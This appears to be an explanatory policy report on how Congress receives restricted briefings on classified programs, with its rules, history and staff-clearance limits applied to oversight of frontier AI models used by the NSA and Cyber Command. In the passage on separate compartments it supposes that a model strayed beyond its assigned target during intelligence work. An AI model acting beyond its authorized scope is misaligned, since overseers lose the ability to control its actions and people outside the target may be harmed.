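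Leaders briefed this way have mostly kept what they heard to themselves. Critics complain that participants can't take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the issues with colleagues. Representative Silvestre Reyes, a former chair of the House committee, said that under President George W. Bush he couldn't bring legal counsel or subject experts to restricted briefings. A leader who ignored such conditions probably wouldn't break any reporting law, but might be told less next time.

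### The Gang of Four and waived programs

By statute, the Gang of Eight procedure covers only covert action, although DeVine notes that officials also use it for other very sensitive intelligence activities. For those activities, they more often brief the Gang of Four, the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. This custom is older than the committees, and neither statute nor the committees' rules mention it. The briefings are generally oral and mostly concern intelligence collection. Officials have sometimes let the committees' staff directors attend, according to Cumming's 2009 edition of *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*.

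The executive's legal argument for this custom relies on the due regard clause. During his 2010 confirmation as Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper said the law gave him some latitude over how to inform the committees, but not over whether to do so. The history of the clause suggests that Congress meant it to be narrow. The 1980 report on it described withholding "certain sensitive aspects" of operations in "extremely rare circumstances". In 1991 Congress gave two examples of exceptionally sensitive matters: operational details of military deployments and extraordinarily sensitive diplomatic contacts. A model's test scores resemble neither, though an unrepaired flaw the model found in a foreign network could well count as a sensitive method.

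A Gang of Four briefing has none of the safeguards that Congress added in 2010. Nobody has to tell other members that it took place or review the restriction after 180 days. But the Director of National Intelligence's 2017 directive on notifying Congress requires a written notification after an oral one. Under the directive, agencies should also report new collection techniques that differ significantly from earlier ones. A chair who hears about a model in conversation can therefore ask for the written version.

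The military equivalent is the waived program. Under section 119(e) of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense can leave information out of a report on a special access program if the Secretary determines that including it would harm national security. The Secretary must decide case by case and give the omitted information and the reason for the waiver to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee. That is at most twelve people, counting the leaders of the appropriations committees' defense subcommittees, and none of them needs to sit on an intelligence committee. Officials usually brief them orally, but the statute doesn't require this, so the leaders could ask for a document.

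Even with a waiver, the Secretary of Defense must notify the defense committees 30 days before a program starts. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, can also waive the 30-day wait under a separate provision of the U.S. Code. If the military's annual reports on special access programs did lapse in 2021, the Secretary no longer needs a waiver to leave information out of them, and might no longer have to give the committee leaders the information a waiver would have required.

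| Procedure | What it covers | Who hears | Basis | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang of Eight | Covert action, and by custom some other intelligence activities | Four party leaders and four intelligence committee leaders | 50 U.S.C. 3093(c) | Every 180 days for covert action |
| Gang of Four | Mostly sensitive intelligence collection | Four intelligence committee leaders | Custom | None required |
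| Waived program | Military special access programs | Chairs and ranking members of the defense committees | 10 U.S.C. 119(e) | None required |
| Sensitive programs that no other law covers | Includes programs the President orders | Four party leaders | 50 U.S.C. 3348a | Annual report |

Under the last of these laws, an office can't spend money on a program until it has briefed the party leaders, according to the U.S. Code. That is a strong condition, but the party leaders also have to run Congress, and the law doesn't require anyone to brief a committee that specializes in the subject.

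### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

Briefings on two programs that began after the attacks of September 11, 2001, were restricted for several years, and officials disagreed about whether the restrictions had a legal basis. Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence in 2009, told the Senate committee that neither program was covert action and that limited notice should not have applied to either. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, had taken a different view of one of them, the interrogation program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *covert action* post.

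On October 4, 2001, President Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without court warrants. Officials briefed the chairs and ranking members of the House and Senate intelligence committees on October 25. They briefed the whole Gang of Eight together in March 2004. Members of Congress or their staff received 17 briefings before the New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, according to a later count by the inspectors general of five agencies.

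Accounts differ on how much the first four understood. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee in 2001, said he left the briefing believing the NSA had changed its technology, not its policy. He said nobody had mentioned eavesdropping on Americans without warrants. Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time and gave many of the briefings, told the inspectors general that no member had ever suggested stopping the program. Both accounts could be true, since a member who did not understand the legal change had no reason to object to it. Senator Jay Rockefeller understood enough to worry, and wrote to Vice President Cheney in 2003 that he could not evaluate the program without help.

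The sharpest dispute concerns a meeting of all eight leaders on March 10, 2004, which the White House called after senior Justice Department officials refused to certify that the surveillance program was legal. Alberto Gonzales, who had been White House counsel, testified in 2007 that the leaders agreed the surveillance should continue. Three of the Democrats who received briefings, Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, disputed his account. Gonzales wrote notes on the meeting, but only some days later. Even the current statute would not settle such a dispute, because it requires the President to record which members received a finding and when, but not what officials told them.

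Once the program was public, the Senate committee set up a seven-member subcommittee to oversee it, and in May 2006 officials briefed both full committees. Congress then passed a temporary law in 2007 and a longer-lasting one in 2008 that authorized much of the surveillance under court supervision, and it protected participating telephone companies from lawsuits. This suggests that wider notice in 2001 might have given the program a firmer legal basis much earlier. When the executive branch prepared notices in 2009 and 2011 about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which had begun under the same program, most members still knew little about it.

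### The CIA interrogation program

The CIA began using what it called enhanced interrogation techniques in August 2002, and waterboarded its first subject, Abu Zubaydah, at least 83 times that month. It briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees, two at a time, in September, after it had approved and used the techniques. The other committee members got their first briefing on September 6, 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By then, 117 of the CIA's 119 known detainees had entered its custody, according to the Senate committee's later study.

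The few members who knew had little success learning more. Graham asked for more information in 2002, but the CIA did not respond, and its officials noted among themselves that he would leave the committee in January. Representative Jane Harman wrote to the CIA in February 2003 to question the policy and urge it not to destroy videotapes of the interrogations. The CIA destroyed them in 2005. Defenders of limited notice say a briefed leader can raise concerns directly with the executive, and both members had done so.

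In 2009, a public argument broke out over what the CIA had said in its September 2002 briefing. Pelosi, who had attended as the senior Democrat on the House committee, said officials had told her they were not using waterboarding. A list of briefings the CIA released that year indicated that they had described the techniques already used on Abu Zubaydah. Porter Goss, the Republican who had attended with her, also said members had understood what the CIA was doing. But Graham, who kept detailed notebooks, found that three of the four briefings the list attributed to him had not happened on the dates given, and the CIA conceded the point. Its director, Leon Panetta, defended his officers' honesty but left it to Congress to judge whether the list was accurate.

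The full committees did much more with the information than their leaders had. Their members added a limit on CIA interrogation methods to an authorization bill, which Congress passed and Bush vetoed in March 2008. In 2009 the Senate committee voted 14 to 1 to open an investigation, and its staff went through millions of pages of CIA records. The summary, released in December 2014, concluded that the CIA had given inaccurate information to the committee's leaders before September 2006 and to the full committee afterward. Wider notice gave the committee enough votes and staff to check the briefings, though it did not in itself make them accurate. Congress put the limit on interrogation methods into law in 2015.

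### Separate compartments

A full committee can also learn about only part of an activity if agencies divide it among compartments. In its August 2026 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee complained of "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programs "that impede oversight". The complaint concerned space, where military units defend satellites that intelligence agencies use. As a partial remedy, the committee described one-time read-ins, which admit members to a program for a particular briefing without continuing access. It thanked the defense committees for endorsing these, which suggests that the barrier lies partly between congressional committees, not only between Congress and the agencies.

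The same problem could easily arise with AI. Parts of the NSA used Anthropic's Mythos 5 until they lost access in June 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The NSA could use such a model to find weaknesses in a foreign telephone network and listen to calls, which is intelligence work under Title 50. US Cyber Command, which shares the NSA's headquarters, could then use the model to shut the network down, which is a military operation under Title 10. The intelligence committees would hear about the listening, and the defense committees would hear about the attack.

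If each use had its own compartment, the committees overseeing one operation might not learn that the other depended on the same model. A dispute with the developer could then stop both operations at once. If the model had also strayed beyond its assigned target during the intelligence work, the committees reviewing the military operation would not know to ask about it. A few legislators could connect the two operations, because the resolutions that created the intelligence committees reserve seats for members of the defense committees. But those members would need to be read into both compartments, and might not be free to tell their colleagues what they noticed.

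The Senate committee holds an annual briefing on space with the heads of the Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites. The committee wants all related compartmented information available there. In a similar briefing on frontier models, the NSA and Cyber Command would need to explain together which models they share and what has gone wrong with them. A one-time read-in would be less useful for AI than for satellites, because developers replace their best models every few months, while a satellite stays much the same for years. Members would need to be read in repeatedly or get continuing access.

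### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

Recent administrations have limited notice in ways that no statute describes. Before the US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the Trump administration told Republican leaders in Congress. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, learned of the strikes only afterward. In October 2025 the administration briefed only Republican senators on its strikes against suspected drug boats, and Warner objected that half the Senate had been excluded. In January 2026 it gave Congress no advance notice of the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, because, Trump said, Congress tends to leak.

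These were military operations, so the covert action law did not govern them. But the briefings lacked the party balance that is an important feature of the Gang of Eight, which has four members from each party if the two parties hold the leadership posts. Briefing only one party's leaders may be as secure as briefing all eight members, but those leaders have less reason to look for faults in the President's plan.

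Five Republican senators also complained in the August 2026 report that Avril Haines, President Biden's Director of National Intelligence, had not notified Congress of any adjustments to intelligence support for Israel during the war in Gaza, even though the Secretary of Defense had reported pauses in weapons shipments. The committee's bill would require such notices. The full committee also reported that it had historically not received timely notice when agencies declassified information about intelligence sources and methods.

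Members who know about a classified activity may still be unable to get their committee to debate it. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden filed two amendments to the classified annex of the intelligence bill, about activities that he said deeply concerned him. The chair, Tom Cotton, ruled that they had missed the committee's deadline, and the committee upheld his ruling 9 to 8. Wyden said he had filed them five days before the meeting and could not discuss the underlying activities there. He wrote that in more than 25 years on the committee, he couldn't recall it refusing to consider an annex amendment at all. The majority may only have been enforcing its deadline.

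Developers told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center about their progress on AI and encryption, but VandeHei mentions no legislators among those who knew. The administration could lawfully have told no one in Congress except the Gang of Four. It might also have argued that it owed Congress no report at all, because research by private companies was not an intelligence activity.

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026 (Curlee, 2026, *After Good Faith*), so the membership of these groups will change in January 2027, when the committees get new chairs. A new chair who was already the ranking member will have heard the same restricted briefings. Any other new chair may have no notes to consult and, for a Gang of Four matter, no written notice that a briefing took place.

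### The case for narrow notice

The executive branch's main argument for limiting briefings is the risk of leaks. Panetta told senators in 2009 that it could be prudent to tell only the committees' leaders when disclosure would put lives at risk, and he promised to discuss with them when to brief everyone else. This argument is persuasive for a raid that is about to begin, but weaker when hundreds of officials and contractors already know the secret, because telling a few dozen legislators then adds little risk. The 1991 negotiators recognized this when they asked the executive branch to apply the same limits to itself. A committee can test the argument by asking how many people have been given access to the information, including employees of the model's developer.

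Some information, such as the details of an unrepaired flaw in hospital software, would be so damaging if leaked that even a small risk seems too high. Critics can accept this and still object to restricting the whole subject to a few leaders. The full committees could learn how many serious flaws the model found, how quickly it found them and whether the government is having them repaired, without learning how to exploit any of them.

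Speed is the easiest of the three arguments to answer. Officials can telephone eight people in an hour, while assembling two committees in secure rooms may take days, which is too long for a hostage rescue. But the urgency ends with the operation, and briefings on the interrogation program stayed restricted for four years. Tests of a frontier model are rarely that urgent. Even the 30-day limit on government access in Order 14409 leaves enough time to brief both intelligence committees.

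## Access for members outside the intelligence committees

Most members of Congress sit on neither intelligence committee, and the laws on reporting secret work rarely entitle them to hear anything directly. Suppose a senator on the Commerce Committee wants to know how an unreleased AI model did on the NSA's tests. She can ask the NSA, which may refuse, or she can ask the Senate Intelligence Committee to share what it knows. The committee can share only what it has received, so she should first find out whether it has the results. Both intelligence committees keep a numbered registry of the classified documents they hold, and any committee member can check it for her.

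### Asking in the Senate

The Senate committee's rules make sharing fairly easy. Under Rule 9.7, printed in the Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), committee members and staff may give classified information to another senator without anyone's prior approval. The senator must need it for an official governmental purpose, and the person sharing it must be doing routine committee work. The rule doesn't say who judges the senator's need to know, so the decision seems to rest with the committee member. It also requires no vote, written request or notice to the agency. A senator outside the committee therefore needs only one willing colleague on it, unless the executive has limited the information to the committee's leaders and that colleague hasn't received it.

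Senate Resolution 400, which appears in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, created the intelligence committee but preserved other Senate committees' authority to review any intelligence activity that directly affects a matter within their jurisdiction. It also preserved the standing committees' authority to obtain "full and prompt access to the product" of intelligence work relevant to them. "Product" usually means finished intelligence. An assessment of what Chinese AI models can do would qualify, but the NSA could argue that its tests of an American model do not.

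The resolution reserves two seats on the intelligence committee for each of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees. It reserves none for the Commerce Committee, which oversees the government's civilian AI testing center, or the Homeland Security Committee, which oversees CISA. Those two committees may have no member who hears about the tests under Executive Order 14409, though they have as much reason as any to follow them.

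### The classified annex

The classified annex to the yearly intelligence bill is harder for a senator to see than the other documents. It contains the agencies' budgets and the Senate Intelligence Committee's directions to them. Its schedule of authorizations has the legal status of public law, according to the committee's August 2026 report, so senators who vote on the bill without reading the annex are voting on law they haven't seen.

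The report says any senator may review the annex, subject to Resolution 400 and the committee's rules. But those rules exclude the annex from the simpler access procedure. Committee members can show it to the executive branch and, for work on intelligence funding, to the House Intelligence Committee and the Senate Appropriations Committee. Anyone else needs prior approval from both the chair and the vice chair, or from the two staff directors acting for them. A senator could argue that the report already gives this approval, but if the committee disagreed, either leader could deny her access.

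She would probably learn more from the annex about spending than about capability. It might show how much an agency planned to spend on computing for AI, or require the agency to report on a particular use. Test results are unlikely to appear in a budget document, so she would need to ask for them separately.

### Asking in the House

A representative outside the committee has a much harder time getting access. Rule 15 of the House Intelligence Committee's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, for the 2025–2026 Congress, lists the people with whom committee members may discuss classified work. The list includes designated members of the Senate Intelligence Committee and the leaders of the appropriations and armed services committees, but not ordinary House members.

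An ordinary representative must apply in writing to the House Intelligence Committee under its Rule 14 and give a specific justification. The committee has to consult the Director of National Intelligence and consider how sensitive the information is, how likely it is to leak and whether the matter falls within the member's jurisdiction. It then takes a recorded vote. It can approve or refuse the request, provide the information in another form, or open it to the whole House. If it refuses, the member can object in writing, and the same committee votes again.

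The required consultation is awkward for AI because the Director of National Intelligence also leads the President's AI task force. If a representative asked the committee for access to check the administration's work on frontier models, the committee would first have to consult the official in charge of much of that work. The director has no veto under the rule, but the executive can also ask in writing for limits on access, and the chair may agree to them after consulting the ranking member.

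Committee leaders can get access more easily than other members. The intelligence chair can admit the chair and ranking member of another committee, such as Energy and Commerce or Homeland Security, without a vote, but must consult the director. The rules don't require that consultation for the leaders of the Armed Services Committee and the defense appropriations subcommittee. An ordinary member would do well to ask the leaders of her own committee to make the request, though they might not be free to tell her what they learned.

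A member whose request succeeds may still not see the most important material. The rules require the committee to take "all necessary steps" to exclude special access programs, controlled access programs and similarly restricted information from what it gives ordinary members and the leaders of most other committees. If the NSA put its test results in such a program, a representative could win the vote without getting to see the results.

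Rule 14 has no separate procedure for the annex. The committee can release it under its power to open information to the whole House, and in past years chairs have invited all representatives to read it in the committee's offices. But the committee decides each time whether to allow this, whereas the Senate committee's report at least states that any senator may apply for access.

For military uses of AI, the House Armed Services Committee is a better place to start than the intelligence committee. Its rules let any representative who asks see its classified holdings, subject to the need to know, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). The quoted passage doesn't mention a vote. If the committee holds the contracts for the Pentagon's classified AI networks, a representative could probably read them much sooner than she could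 get anything from the intelligence committee.

The House could also simplify its procedure. House committees adopt new rules at the start of each Congress, while the Senate committee's rules carry over until it changes them. In January 2027, the House committee could let its chair and ranking member approve requests jointly, as they already can for information that the committee has previously released to another member. Both parties would still have a check on requests, but the whole committee would not have to vote on each one.

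### Reading, notes and later discussion

Once a member has permission, the two chambers treat her more alike.

| Step | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy oath | None for senators | Required of every representative once per Congress |
| Where she reads | The committee's secure rooms, or another approved space | The committee's offices, unless it votes to let her store the material |
| Notes | The committee may keep notes from closed meetings | The committee keeps all notes, unless it votes otherwise |
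| Closed briefings | Open to outsiders who need the information for their duties | She may listen but not take part |
| Records | The committee records who received what | The committee also records when, and tells the agency |

Members outside the intelligence committees can't take the most sensitive material back to their desks. The Congressional Research Service says senators may not store top secret documents in their personal offices or discuss anything above secret there. The House requires a specially certified secure room for top secret material. Few members have an aide with the clearance to go with them, so they often have to work through a technical document alone and remember it afterward.

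The limits on discussion may matter more. Under Resolution 400, a senator who receives protected information from the committee may disclose it only in a closed session of the Senate. Read literally, this prevents two senators who aren't on the committee from comparing what they read, even in a secure room. They can presumably still talk to the committee members who gave them the information. In the House, a member outside the intelligence committee must agree to follow its secrecy rules, which don't let her brief the rest of her own committee.

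This makes it hard for members to act on what they learn. A representative who learned that an agency was relying on an unsafe model couldn't explain to colleagues why they should support her amendment. She could ask a member of the intelligence committee to raise the matter, since any committee member can require the committee to consider notifying the whole House. The committee would then vote on whether to do so and whether to seek a closed session or public disclosure. The Senate committee must promptly alert the Senate or another committee to matters that need its attention, and must report to the Senate on intelligence activities at least quarterly.

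### The notices on phone records

The best test of how useful such access is came in 2010 and 2011, when Congress decided three times whether to extend section 215 of the Patriot Act. The law's public text let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. A member who read only that text would not have guessed that the NSA was secretly using it to collect records of a very large share of Americans' phone calls, including the numbers and the length of each call but not what people said.

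In December 2009, the Justice Department sent the intelligence committees a five-page classified paper on this program and a related one for internet records. The department proposed that the committees let every member of Congress read the paper, but only in a committee's secure rooms, for a limited period and with committee staff present. Members could not copy it or take their notes away.

On February 23, 2010, the leaders of the Senate committee invited their colleagues to read the paper, and the chair of the House committee did the same the next day. The Senate passed a one-year extension on February 24 and the House followed on February 25, so members had almost no time to read the paper or ask questions about it.

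The department sent an updated paper in February 2011, the same month that Congress extended the law until late May. The Senate committee again invited all senators to read it. The House committee, under its new chair, Mike Rogers, did not pass on the invitation and held classified briefings for members instead. Representatives first elected in November 2010 therefore had no chance to read either version before the House voted in May 2011 to extend the law for four years. No public count exists of how many members of either chamber read the papers.

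The executive branch later relied heavily on these offers. After Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the phone program in June 2013, President Obama said that every member of Congress had been briefed on it. That August, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews such surveillance in secret, reasoned that Congress had extended the law knowing how the government and the court interpreted it, and so had accepted that interpretation. A federal trial judge in New York used a similar argument in December when he dismissed a challenge by the American Civil Liberties Union.

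The appeals court disagreed in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), holding that Congress could not have approved an interpretation that many of its members, and the whole public, did not know about. It cited the restrictions on reading the papers and the lack of any broad debate. This view is more convincing, especially for the House in 2011. But by the time of the ruling, the program had run for years, supported by the argument that Congress had approved the interpretation.

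A notice about a frontier model could have the same effect. If the executive offered all members a short paper on how it used a model to sort intercepted messages, and Congress then renewed the surveillance law involved, government lawyers could argue that Congress had approved the use. Members would therefore have good reason to ask for several weeks to read the paper before any vote, and to put objections in writing. The executive can fairly reply that it can't make members read what it offers, but that reply is much weaker if it offers the paper only a day before the vote.

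### Classified briefings for all senators

When a whole chamber is briefed, members don't have to request access individually. In June 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties announced three briefings on AI. Axios (2023) reported that the classified one would cover how the US military and its adversaries were using AI. The Senate AI Working Group, which the same four senators led, called it the first classified briefing solely on AI for all senators.

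About 70 senators attended the classified AI briefing on July 11, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*. The speakers included the Director of National Intelligence, the deputy secretary of defense, and the head of the agency that analyzes satellite images. Schumer called the briefing a "candid, wake up call," which suggests that senators heard something new but doesn't indicate what. The assigned question was about how AI is used, so a senator could have learned a lot about military projects without learning what the best models could do.

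On September 14, 2026, Schumer, by then the minority leader, asked for another classified Senate briefing. He wanted senior officials to explain how the administration tests frontier models before deployment and judges severe risks, how it keeps advanced chips from China, and how it plans to defend hospitals, power grids and other services against AI-enabled attacks. His statement gave no date and named no officials, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). As of early December, no public report showed that the briefing had taken place, so there are no reactions from senators to compare with those of 2023.

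If the briefing does take place, officials could tell senators in an hour or two how many models the government has tested, which dangerous abilities it found, who decides whether a model is safe to release, and what has gone wrong. This would help a senator decide whether new legislation is urgent. Senators could also discuss the information with one another in the room, which they cannot do when each reads it alone.

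Officials would probably leave out compartmented details in front of a hundred senators, and there would be little time for follow-up questions. Many senators would also have little experience of their own to judge the answers by. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* that Senate offices can use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the center of the debate over AI safety.

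A classified briefing could make some information harder to use. The administration's testing framework is apparently unclassified, but a senator who first heard its terms in a classified session might not know which parts she could repeat. It would be safer to ask for a written copy of the framework and keep the briefing for the test results. Other requests for the framework have had little success. Two Democratic senators wrote to officials about the industry's influence on it, and it was still unreleased in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Despite an agreement in September, the administration also declined to give key documents on the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

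Senators can also learn from people outside the government. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for September 16 with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, and with Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Such experts can't reveal the NSA's results, but they can explain what public evidence shows about the models. Senators can repeat what they hear to their staff and voters.

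## Staff clearances and technical help

A senator who reads an AI model's test results in a secure room may not understand them, and she may have nobody she is allowed to ask. Any adviser needs a security clearance, a need to know and often a read-in (formal admission to a specific program), and few people in Congress meet all of these requirements for any one program.

### The Rockefeller letter

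On July 17, 2003, officials briefed the leaders of the House and Senate intelligence committees on the NSA's warrantless surveillance program. Afterward Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand. According to the text reposted by Daily Kos, he said the program raised "profound oversight issues" but that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because the security restrictions kept him from consulting staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the program, much less endorse it.

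The letter does not seem to have brought Rockefeller any help. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the journalist James Risen as finding no evidence that Cheney replied. UPI (2005) reported that Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the program became public. According to The Washington Times (2005), Roberts called himself "puzzled" by the letter and disputed that Rockefeller had been deeply concerned. The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’* reported that Cheney later suggested Rockefeller had written it to cover himself. Roberts and Cheney may be right about how strongly Rockefeller objected at the time, but even a senator with no objections would have needed the same help to judge whether he should object.

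Rockefeller's committee already employed staff with high clearances. They couldn't advise him because the program's restrictions excluded them, so a rule allowing more staff clearances would not have solved his problem.

Legislators would need technical advice to interpret many answers about AI. Suppose officials report that a model completed 12 of the 40 steps in a simulated attack on a power company, and conclude that it isn't dangerous. A legislator without technical advice might find this reassuring. An engineer might notice that the model got stuck on a step that any competent hacker could have done for it, and that nobody had tested it on the remaining 27.

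Other questions need a lawyer as well as an engineer. One is whether it counts as a search of Americans' communications when a model reads intercepted messages and passes only the relevant ones to analysts. The answer may depend on what the system stores about the messages it rejects, which an engineer would have to explain. A legislator can handle simpler questions alone, such as how many models the agency has and who approved their use.

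### Committee staff and personal aides

Committee staff are usually best placed to help. On the Senate Intelligence Committee, they may see classified material if they have the right clearance and a need to know. The committee and its two staff directors decide who has that need, according to the rules in the Congressional Record.

Each senator on the committee also has a designee, a committee employee with SCI clearance who is assigned to that senator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*. A designee is especially useful to a senator in the minority, who might not want to depend on the chair's staff. Members of the House Intelligence Committee had no designees when Representative Jackie Speier complained about this in 2016. The House does let the Speaker and the minority leader each choose a leadership aide with the same access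 as that committee's staff.

Most members have to rely on their personal aides, and both chambers limit how many aides can hold clearances. The Congressional Research Service puts the normal limit at two per office in each chamber. Senators can have a third cleared aide if they sit on the Armed Services, Foreign Relations or Homeland Security committee, or on one of two appropriations subcommittees. The Commerce Committee isn't on that list, despite its role in overseeing AI testing. However, either party's Senate leader can waive the limits.

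The level of clearance matters more than the number. Each senator can have one personal aide with access to SCI, but a House member's personal aides can go no higher than top secret. If the NSA holds its test results as SCI, no representative can take a personal aide to read them. This applies even to an aide who already has SCI access through service in the military reserves, according to AGI's *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026). (AGI here is the American Governance Institute, a nonprofit that works on strengthening Congress.)

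The House Armed Services Committee gives personal aides somewhat more access than the rest of the House does. Each member of the committee may designate one personal aide, plus an alternate, who can review the committee's classified holdings if they have a top secret clearance and a need to know. That could be enough to review the Pentagon's AI contracts, if the contracts contain no compartmented information.

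### The Senate's change and the House's refusal

Senators' personal aides were also barred from SCI until 2021. Senator Chris Murphy told Bloomberg Government that about 280 Senate staff had SCI clearance in early 2020, but that they worked for committees and only 37 of the 100 senators had access to one. In September 2019, Murphy had proposed an amendment to give every senator a cleared aide. He withdrew it because Mitch McConnell, then the majority leader, opposed it. Murphy said McConnell never explained why.

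In November 2021, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced that each senator could designate one aide to apply for SCI access, according to First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021). The change needed no statute because the limits are in the Senate's security manual. The director of the Office of Senate Security, whom the two party leaders choose, can revise the manual.

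The House could act just as easily. The Office of House Security, under the Sergeant at Arms, maintains the manual that contains the House's limits. In March 2026 AGI asked the House Appropriations Committee to order the manual revised within 60 days so that each representative could have one aide eligible for SCI. The bar was still in place in late May, according to the Congressional Research Service.

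Supporters of wider access say it would cost little. AGI points out that the background investigation for SCI is the same as for top secret, so an aide who already has a top secret clearance needs no new investigation. The Congressional Budget Office found that an earlier Senate proposal would have "no budgetary impact", according to *Senate Should Expand Capacity to Conduct Oversight Over Classified Programs*, by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The group's more important argument is that a member with an expert beside her can challenge what officials tell her.

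The main argument against clearing more staff is the risk of leaks. Kyzer (2021) acknowledged in *Senators Seek to Change Security Clearance Rules* that congressional staff have leaked before. She also quoted Sean Bigley, a lawyer who handles clearance cases, as saying that the staff of a handful of committees do the vast majority of classified work. If so, most of the new clearances would go largely unused but would still give foreign intelligence services more people to target.

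The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit how many people have access to any one compartment, but a weaker reason to make every House aide ineligible. The executive branch has hundreds of thousands of people cleared at this level, so 435 more would add little, and each would still need a reason to see a particular document. Bigley's point is also less convincing for AI, because some of the committees responsible for AI do little classified work now. A cautious House could start with members of the intelligence and armed services committees and the defense appropriations subcommittee, as reformers have proposed before.

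### Who grants access, and how long it takes

The House and Senate decide how many aides may apply for clearances, but executive agencies investigate the applicants and grant the clearances. An agency could refuse to clear more congressional staff. However, a Senate aide told Bloomberg Government that officials usually follow the wishes of the appropriations committees, which control their agencies' budgets.

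A cleared aide must also have a need to know, and Congress and the executive branch disagree about who decides that. Under congressional rules, the aide's own office decides. The executive branch holds that the agency that originated the information does, according to POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*. In practice the agency can usually enforce its view, because it controls read-ins. A committee has more freedom with documents already in its own safes.

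Congressional staff can wait a year or more for a clearance, according to AGI. The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up DOD Must Finish Long Overdue Background Check IT System* puts the time for a top secret clearance across the government at more than 200 days, 80 percent longer than the official goal. Neither figure is very reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in December 2025 that the government's data on clearance times had significant reliability problems. The House Sergeant at Arms reported on waits for congressional staff, but limited the report's release by marking it as controlled information.

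These delays are particularly bad for work on AI. A representative who takes office in January 2027 and applies at once for an aide's clearance might get it halfway through her two-year term, by which time developers could have replaced the model she was worried about. House aides also can't get interim clearances, which let executive branch employees start work while an investigation continues. The White House got an even faster route in January 2025, when President Trump let his White House Counsel grant clearances that included SCI. Representative Gerald Connolly criticized this as a security risk in the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Connolly Emphasizes the National Security Risk* (2025).

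A committee that needs help quickly would do better to hire someone who already has a clearance. That person has probably worked for an intelligence agency or a contractor, and might know little about frontier models despite knowing a lot about surveillance.

### Advisers, auditors and inspectors

Congress can also get technical help from outside its own staff. The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

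| Source | What it can obtain | Main limit | Speed | Independence from the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's technical advisory group | What the committee's leaders agree to share | Can't demand anything itself | Weeks, if members already have clearances | High, though members may have ties to developers |
| GAO | Agency records and interviews | Agencies can withhold core intelligence matters | Six months or more | High, because it works for Congress |
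| Inspectors general | Most of their agency's records | Senior officials can stop some reviews | Months to a year | Partial, because they belong to the executive |
| Cleared outside researchers | What officials read them into | Agencies control access | Days for a one-time read-in, perhaps a year for a clearance | Varies with their employer |

In the late 1990s, the Senate Intelligence Committee formed a Technical Advisory Group of scientists and other experts from outside the government. The group studied the NSA and warned that it was falling behind changes in communications technology. The committee's own staff would have found it hard to make that judgment with the same authority. The committee's current rules still allow this kind of help, because the chair and vice chair can jointly approve sharing classified information with "specified non-governmental persons who support intelligence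 activities" if those people have clearances and a need to know.

A similar group for AI would have trouble finding neutral members. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for, or own shares in, the companies that make them. The committee could still use these experts if it disclosed their interests to its members and kept them away from rivals' trade secrets. Because both leaders must approve the sharing, either party can also block an expert.

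GAO can follow a subject for years and normally has a legal right to agency records, though intelligence is a partial exception. Under the 2011 Intelligence Community Directive 114, agencies should generally cooperate with GAO, but they generally withhold information about core activities such as collection, analysis and counterintelligence. GAO also can't sue for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. GAO could probably audit how an agency buys AI models and whether its use-case inventory is complete, but would have much more trouble learning how well a model picks targets for surveillance.

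GAO might be able to audit the NSA's model testing. If the agency describes the testing as network protection to avoid the duty to inform the intelligence committees, it can hardly tell GAO that the same testing is core intelligence work. A committee could press the agency to choose between these descriptions by asking GAO for an audit.

Such an audit would take time. In its August 2026 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee asked GAO to audit the intelligence agencies' help with vetting visa applicants, and gave it 180 days to deliver a first briefing. GAO may also have less money. A spending bill that the House Appropriations Committee approved in May 2026 would cut its budget by 25 percent, to $611.9 million, according to Roll Call.

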